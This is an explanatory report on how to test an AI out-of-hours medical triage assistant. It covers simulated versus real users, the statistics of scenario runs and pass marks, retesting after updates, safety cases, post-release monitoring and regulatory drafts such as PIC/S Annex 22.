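Lim and colleagues then tested five models as the clinical software, using Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the patient and Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade. Each model faced 14 hazard scenarios in each of ten clinical settings, three times each, for 420 dialogues per model. The last column below shows the results after applying the correction formula with the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity.

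| Model tested | Dialogues passed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 24% |

The corrected figures are rough because they assume that the grader was as accurate on these dialogues as on the 240 synthetic ones, although the hazards were partly different. Uncertainty about the grader's specificity alone means that Gemini's corrected score could be anywhere from 77% to 93%. Gemini also graded its own conversations, and its lead over Claude was only five points. Without human labels for each model's dialogues, nobody can tell whether it scored its own more leniently.

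The models did worst in emergencies. When a patient reported a warning symptom related to the clinic's area, they passed 18% of dialogues on average, and the best two passed 30%. For unrelated emergencies, the average pass rate was 33%. By contrast, they passed 81% of the dialogues that tested whether the software would falsely claim to be human.

Some of the emergency failures may be due to the library's rule against unprompted advice to call an ambulance. The software was also supposed to keep asking its questions after acknowledging the emergency, so a model that stopped and sent the patient to hospital could fail. A clinician would have to read these transcripts to find out how many of the failures would endanger anyone, and should start with them because the results are so poor.

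### Simulated users and real people

The best evidence on whether simulated patients can stand in for people comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 adults in the UK received written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Each was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's.

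Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

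| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Simulated users of the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group did. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

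People often left out symptoms and often missed the models' correct suggestions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, roughly twice as often as people named one in their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and people were little better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

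The simulated users did better than the people and varied far less. The experiment included ten simulated conversations for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, the simulated users chose the right level of care either all ten times or never, so ten runs of one script are a poor substitute for ten people.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users scored ten percentage points higher on level of care, real users scored only two to three points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they do not support using simulated scores to predict real ones.

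The comparison is a harsher test than MATRIX would face. GPT-4o had to make the final decision as well as describe the symptoms, and telling it to have no medical knowledge can't remove what it has learned. A MATRIX patient only supplies messages. Bean and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap came from the descriptions and how much from the decisions. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users.

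### Simulation as a screen

Testers can simulate a patient reporting a heart attack a thousand times overnight without putting anyone at risk. They can also keep the script fixed while they change the assistant, which they can't do with real people. Simulation is therefore a good way to screen assistants before trials with patients. Simulated users tended to do better than real ones, so an assistant that mishandles emergencies even in simulation should not go on to a trial.

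A pass is much weaker evidence, because a grader that reads only the transcript will approve a conversation in which the assistant gives the right advice but the patient misunderstands it. Much of the loss in the Oxford study happened at that point. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real users before any public release. Lim and colleagues present MATRIX as a tool for pre-market use and accept that monitoring in real use has to follow.

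Testers can also use human conversations to improve the simulation. If about half of people leave out something important in their first message, about half of the simulated patients should too. Testers can then compare which facts people and simulated patients disclose and how soon, which is a stricter check than asking whether a conversation sounds real.

Testing with people costs less than developers might fear. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, before platform fees and the doctors' time. Collecting the data took nearly eight weeks. A health service could run such a test before launching an assistant, but not every time the supplier updates the model.

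## Sample sizes, pass marks and what a pass justifies

A health service can't repeat a trial with real users after every update, so most decisions about the assistant will rest on scenario runs. Doctors have to write the scenarios and someone has to check the replies, which limits how many scenarios testers can use and how often they can run each one.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

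Repeated runs can expose failures that happen only some of the time. If the assistant mishandles a scenario in a fraction *f* of runs, the chance that *m* runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With a 10% failure rate, five runs have only a 41% chance of including a failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs. With a 1% failure rate, it takes 299.

But extra runs of one scenario are little evidence of how the system handles other patients. Statisticians call the runs of one scenario a cluster, and measure how alike results within a cluster are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every scenario always passes or always fails.

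Suppose the assistant fails 10% of runs overall and ρ is 0.8. The chance that two runs of one scenario both fail is

0.1² + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.082

After one failure, a second run of the same scenario therefore fails 82% of the time, while a run of a different scenario fails 10% of the time. Testers learn little new from repeating the scenario.

If testers run *k* scenarios *m* times each, the results are worth about

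*km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent observations. Fifty scenarios run ten times each give 500 ÷ 8.2, or about 61. The table shows other ways to spend 500 runs.

| Scenarios × runs | Independent observations | Margin of error if 10% of all runs fail | Chance of seeing a failure in a scenario that fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | ±2.6 points | 10% |
| 100 × 5 | 119 | ±5.4 points | 41% |
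| 50 × 10 | 61 | ±7.5 points | 65% |
| 25 × 20 | 31 | ±10.6 points | 88% |
| 10 × 50 | 12 | ±16.7 points | 99.5% |

Testers need many scenarios to estimate the assistant's average performance. If repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.8, repeating 50 scenarios can never give more information about that average than 50 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5, independent observations. To find out whether the assistant ever mishandles the message from the man with the tight chest, testers need to run that message many times.

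Writing a scenario usually takes longer than checking a reply, which favours running each scenario more than once. If a scenario takes a doctor 60 minutes to write, a reply takes one minute to check, and scores from repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.8, then √(60 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about four, runs per scenario give the most precise average for a fixed amount of time. In 100 hours, doctors could write 93 scenarios and check four runs of each, equivalent to 109 independent observations. With one run each they could complete 98 scenarios, equivalent to 98 observations, and with ten runs each 85 scenarios, equivalent to 104. Precision hardly changes across this range, so testers can choose the number of runs by how much they want to catch occasional failures.

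Testers can estimate ρ by calculating Fleiss' kappa on the pass or fail verdicts from a pilot. For the table of four messages, this gives 0.48, though four scenarios are far too few for a reliable estimate.

If no run fails, ρ can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is to count each scenario once. For 500 runs across 50 scenarios with no failures, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 runs were independent. Variants of one case also belong in the same cluster. The 64 emergency responses in the main ChatGPT Health test covered only two patients, so they were much closer to two independent observations than to 64.

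### Setting pass marks

An acceptance criterion is the result, fixed before testing, that a system must reach to pass. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicines manufacturing, sets out clear rules for choosing one. PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an international group of medicines inspectorates, and it consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. The draft excludes language models from critical uses, but its testing rules suit the assistant well:

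- An expert in the process sets and approves the criteria before testing starts.
- The criteria may differ between subgroups, and each subgroup needs enough test data for adequate statistical confidence.
- The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- Testers must document, investigate and justify any failure to meet a criterion and any test data they leave out.

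To apply the third rule, the health service would first have to measure how often its telephone nurses miss emergencies. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) met the same issue in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it and developers try out the current rules on real products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), some of the agency's expert advisers thought automated transcription might need an error rate below 1%, but clinicians acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. The advisers preferred criteria that combine the frequency of errors with their severity.

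A single pass mark can reward the wrong behaviour. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from British medical guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations, meaning invented content that could mislead a clinical decision, in 333 tests, while GPT-4o produced six in 80. But SmartGuideline also responded in 35 tests (10.5%) that it couldn't answer when the relevant information was available, which GPT-4o never did. A criterion for hallucinations alone would have passed this early version despite these omissions, which its developers later worked to reduce.

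The pass criterion should also apply to a confidence bound rather than the observed rate. If the limit for missed emergencies is 5% and the assistant misses 4% of them in a small test, its true rate could easily be 7%.

### A plan for the out-of-hours assistant

Suppose the nurses under-triage 5% of emergencies and send 30% of mild cases to a doctor needlessly. The service decides the assistant must do better on both, and sets four criteria before testing. The results in the table are invented, and the bounds are one-sided upper 95% confidence bounds, adjusted for clustering with a ρ of 0.8.

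| Group | Scenarios × runs | Failure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable emergencies | 20 × 299 | Advice to stay at home | No failures | None |
| Wider range of emergencies | 400 × 5 | Anything less than an ambulance | Bound below 5% | 3%, bound 4.6% |
| Mild cases | 200 × 5 | Needless advice to see a doctor | Bound below 30% | 22%, bound 27% |
| Incomplete or out-of-scope messages | 100 × 5 | No required question or redirection | Bound below 15% | 7%, bound 12% |

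The assistant passes. If it had failed 4% of the 2,000 runs in the second group, the bound would have been 5.8% and the assistant would have been rejected, even though 4% is lower than the nurses' failure rate.

The first group sets a separate limit for the most severe hazard, advice so indefensible that it disqualifies a version. If a version gives no such advice in 299 runs of a scenario, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that scenario is below 1%. The 20 scenarios need no statistical correction for their number because a version has to pass all of them. A version with a failure rate of 1% or more on even one scenario would pass the full set at most 5% of the time.

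Good systems can easily fail this criterion. An assistant that gives indefensible advice once in 10,000 runs has only a 55% chance of completing all 5,980 test runs without a failure. The service could instead run each scenario 473 times and allow one failure, which supports the same 1% limit, but it has to choose between the two rules before testing. If testers repeat a failed 299-run test, a scenario with a true failure rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

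For the wider range of emergencies, a good assistant's chance of passing depends on the number of scenarios. With 400 scenarios, an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% passes about one time in 20, one with a 3% rate about two times in three, and one with a 2% rate nearly always. With 50 scenarios, even an assistant with a 2% failure rate would pass only about 30% of the time, because the bound would stay below 5% only if it failed none of them.

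The plan requires 720 scenarios and 9,480 replies. If doctors spend an hour on each scenario and a minute on each reply, the work will take about 880 hours, half the time doctors spent checking the first edition of *LiveClin*. A model grader could sort the replies to the unmistakable emergencies, with doctors reading every reply it flags and a sample of the rest.

Participants in a workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* pointed out that a low error rate before release can still put many people at risk when a system is used at scale. If 100 of the assistant's 10,000 monthly messages are emergencies, a 5% limit permits five missed emergencies a month. The nurses would miss as many, which is an argument for accepting the limit, but the service should state the number of missed emergencies when it sets the criterion.

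### Retesting after an update

Under the PIC/S draft, a manufacturer has to document every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, evaluate whether it requires a retest, and fully justify any decision not to retest. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and MHRA found that knowing the type of technical change is not enough. For instance, removing a clinician's confirmation step from a skin cancer tool may leave the model unchanged but alter the tool's risks considerably.

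A workable rule for the assistant would sort changes by what they can affect:

1. After a change to the model, its instructions or its reasoning settings, testers rerun the whole plan.
2. After a change to one reference document or to the app's screens, they run the 20 unmistakable emergencies 29 times each, along with every scenario that involves the changed part. Any failure triggers the whole plan.
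3. The new version has to meet the original pass marks. The upper bound on any increase in missed emergencies must also be below two percentage points.
4. Until it passes, patients keep using the old version.

For the third step, testers compare the two versions scenario by scenario, which removes much of the variation between cases. Suppose the new version's failure rate is on average 0.5 percentage points higher over the 400 emergencies, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 15 ÷ √400, or 0.75 points, so the upper bound on the increase is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.75, or about 1.7 points, and the update passes. The original limit of 5% must still apply, because if testers compared each version only with the one before, five updates in a row could each add nearly two points to the failure rate.

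Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A version whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so a developer who submits 14 such versions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Reused scenarios also become a weaker test, because developers learn which ones the assistant failed and fix those failures. PIC/S wants test data kept away from the people who build the model, with a record of when and how often testers have used it. The service could keep 100 of the 400 emergencies hidden from the developers and replace any they have seen.

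Regulators call an agreed rule of this kind a predetermined change control plan. It lets a manufacturer make specified updates without a new application each time. An FDA official told the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 21 November 2024 that such a plan must describe the modifications in detail and how the manufacturer will validate them, according to the meeting minutes. FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

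Safe Summarisation, an AI Airlock product from NHS England that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, shows how a plan can work with a language model. Its plan covers changes to the instructions, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. Each type of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off, and a change that misses its threshold can't go ahead. The thresholds use the same measures that the developers track in daily use, such as the hallucination rate.

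The UK published draft regulations in 2026 that would recognise change control plans only for products that an independent body has to approve. This would exclude Class I devices, the lowest risk class, which manufacturers can declare compliant themselves.

### From a passed suite to safe use

The plan shows that one version of the assistant met certain pass marks on 720 scenarios, as judged by certain graders. The service wants to conclude from this that the assistant is safe enough to offer to patients at night, but that conclusion requires four further premises.

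**A pass assumes that the scenarios cover the hazards.** The confidence bounds are calculated as if the 400 emergencies were a random sample of those that patients will report. Doctors wrote them, so the bounds hold only as far as real emergencies resemble them, and they don't apply to hazards that nobody imagined. The service can strengthen this premise by basing scenarios on cases drawn at random from ambulance and hospital records. Systems in real use can also go beyond their intended purpose. With TORTUS, a tool in the AI Airlock that writes up consultations, about 39% of notes in real use contained such output without active guardrails, and 20% did with them.

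Relying on a pass assumes that the grading is sound. Errors by a model grader or a tired doctor can pass an assistant that should have failed. The MHRA concluded from the Safe Summarisation work that a model grader isn't enough on its own.

**Relying on a pass means assuming that patients use the version that was tested.** But the supplier may alter the model, or an engineer may change a setting on the live system. MHRA reports developers' concern that outside suppliers' models can change in ways that are hard to link to any particular update. FDA's advisory committee discussed devices that send queries to consumer AI services, and acknowledged that manufacturers may have little information about the underlying model.

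**Users behave as the scenarios assume.** TORTUS's guardrail against manipulation through planted instructions significantly reduced out-of-scope output in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system. The drop from 39% to 20% presumably came from other controls. A second mechanism, which removes hallucinated content, worked equally well in both settings. For the out-of-hours assistant, the greater danger is what patients leave out or misunderstand, as the Oxford study of simulated and real users found.

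If the service is 95% sure of each of the four premises, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it can be only 81% sure that all four hold. Running the 20 unmistakable emergencies another thousand times would not reduce the remaining 19% doubt. The doctors would make better use of their time by spending a few days reading real conversations.

A safety case makes these premises visible. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The main claim sits at the top, and each supporting claim has its own evidence and a person responsible for it. For the assistant, part of it might look like this:

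| Premise | Evidence | Finding that would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the hazards | Hazard analysis; cases drawn from ambulance records | An incident that matches no scenario |
| The grading is sound | Doctors' blind labels on a sample of this version's replies | Doctors overturn more verdicts than expected |
| Patients use the tested version | Saved model version, instructions, settings and documents | Fixed test messages suddenly get different advice |
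| Users behave as assumed | A study with volunteers; a sample of real conversations | Patients omit key symptoms more often than the test messages do |

The last column matters most after release, because it lists the events that should make staff doubt the original decision. A developer who writes a safety case has an interest in its conclusion, so the service should ask someone independent to look for the weakest premise.

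### Statistical bounds with monitoring

Many regulators and researchers accept that testing before release will always leave doubt, and want monitoring after release to address it. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA argued that tailored monitoring after release should complement review before release. The agency may make monitoring a condition for certain devices. The paper was for discussion and set no numerical pass marks.

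FDA's advisory committee wanted automated ways to track how people use a generative device, whether its data drift, and whether it hallucinates or causes harm. It also discussed an interim stage of deployment before large-scale release. In September 2026, a UK national commission on AI in healthcare made a similar proposal for staged authorisation, modelled on a learner driver's L-plates, with continuous monitoring in real use, according to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has not yet responded to the proposal, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

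Staged release limits the number of patients exposed to an undiscovered fault, and real use supplies messages that no scenario writer would have invented. But monitoring is slow to detect rare failures. Suppose an update doubles the assistant's rate of missed emergencies from 3% to 6%, and the service can trace what happened to all 100 emergency patients each month. The service expects three misses a month and sets its alarm at seven, which keeps false alarms to about one month in 30. The faulty update raises the average to six misses, so the alarm goes off in only 39% of months. On average, the service would notice the fault after two and a half months and about 15 missed emergencies. Rerunning the 400 emergency scenarios before release would have stopped the same update about 99% of the time.

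Monitoring can also be too sensitive to changes that matter less. The same service would have about 7,000 mild cases a month. If needless referrals rose from 22% to 24% of these, the change would be statistically clear within a month, but the service might easily handle the 140 extra appointments. This illustrates MHRA's finding that statistically detectable change and clinically important change differ.

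Monitors need to look at many replies together. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes an AI tool that rated the risk of production incidents at a drug company. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved it. The reviewers noticed that one site never had a high-risk incident only when they compared several months of ratings. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so the words the tool relied on were missing.

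Another objection is that small and rural hospitals lack the data systems to comply with heavy monitoring requirements. A member of FDA's committee warned that such requirements could deprive these hospitals of AI tools.

### Deterministic models for critical uses

The PIC/S draft is stricter. In critical manufacturing applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows AI only if the model is fixed and gives identical outputs for identical inputs. It says generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications. In less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

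This rule is reasonable in a medicines factory, because one wrong decision about a batch can affect thousands of patients and inspectors must be able to reproduce decisions. The inputs, such as images of vials on a production line, are narrow enough for a conventional classifier, so manufacturers give up little by avoiding language models.

The rule is less convincing as a general principle, because a deterministic model can still be consistently wrong or sensitive to wording. The draft excludes language models by name, so it would exclude even a deterministic one, although the draft's stated reason, variable output, would no longer apply. The stronger reason to exclude a language model, deterministic or not, is that nobody can list every input it could receive.

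The draft also relies on human checking for non-critical uses, and evidence on how well that works is mixed. A radiologist told FDA's committee that in a review of 3,000 reports drafted by generative AI, about 4.8% of the drafts contained a clinically significant error. After radiologists edited them, the rate fell to 1% (or 0.5%, according to another figure in the meeting minutes). But participants in the AI Airlock noted that people may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. The PIC/S draft partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to monitor the performance of the person making the final decision if they tested the model less because of that person's role.

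The restriction may not remain in the final text. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari. At a meeting reported by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), industry representatives asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, confirms that the agency was still considering the responses. The agency asked experts what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The text was still a draft in November 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

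Annex 22 concerns factories and would not apply to the out-of-hours assistant. Some participants in MHRA's 2025 workshop proposed a comparable limit for clinical software, with "no-go areas" where a language model should never act without human oversight. As a compromise, the service could use fixed rules that check each message for combinations such as chest pain with sweating, show ambulance advice immediately when they find one, and leave everything else to the language model. Testers could check the rules exhaustively, but the rules would miss patients who describe their symptoms in unexpected words.

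### Prospective studies with real users

The strictest view is that only a prospective study, which follows real users from when they start using the system, can show that it benefits anyone. The Oxford study is the best argument for this view, because the models' medical knowledge did not help people choose the right level of care. A pass on scenarios shows that the assistant gives acceptable advice, but not that patients follow it or end up healthier than they would have with the telephone line.

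FDA's committee encouraged trials using real-world evidence and heard examples of what can be learned from outcome data. At the University of California San Diego, an AI model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reduced sepsis deaths. Another tool there, for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, at first influenced 20% of clinical decisions, but the hospital dropped it in 2020 once better tests were available. No set of scenarios would have shown that the second tool was no longer needed, since it may have been as accurate as before.

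Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the best kind of study. The radiologist Keith Dreyer considered rigid comparative trials inefficient for technology that keeps changing, and preferred continuous validation at each hospital. Apurv Soni, a committee member, worried about giving up comparisons and suggested natural experiments as a compromise, for example when one clinic adopts a tool before another.

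The numbers support both of them. A randomised trial would need about 1,500 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of missed emergencies from 5% to 3% with the assistant. At 100 emergencies a month, collecting them would take two and a half years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in needless referrals from 30% to 25%, the trial would need about 1,250 mild cases in each group, which the service could collect in less than two weeks.

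A trial therefore can't come before every release. If one were required to check for rare harms, patients would be kept waiting for a version that had been replaced by the time the results arrived. A trial could instead randomise patients between the telephone line and the current version of the assistant, whichever that is at the time, with the retesting rule in force throughout. The result would apply to the service as patients receive it, including updates.
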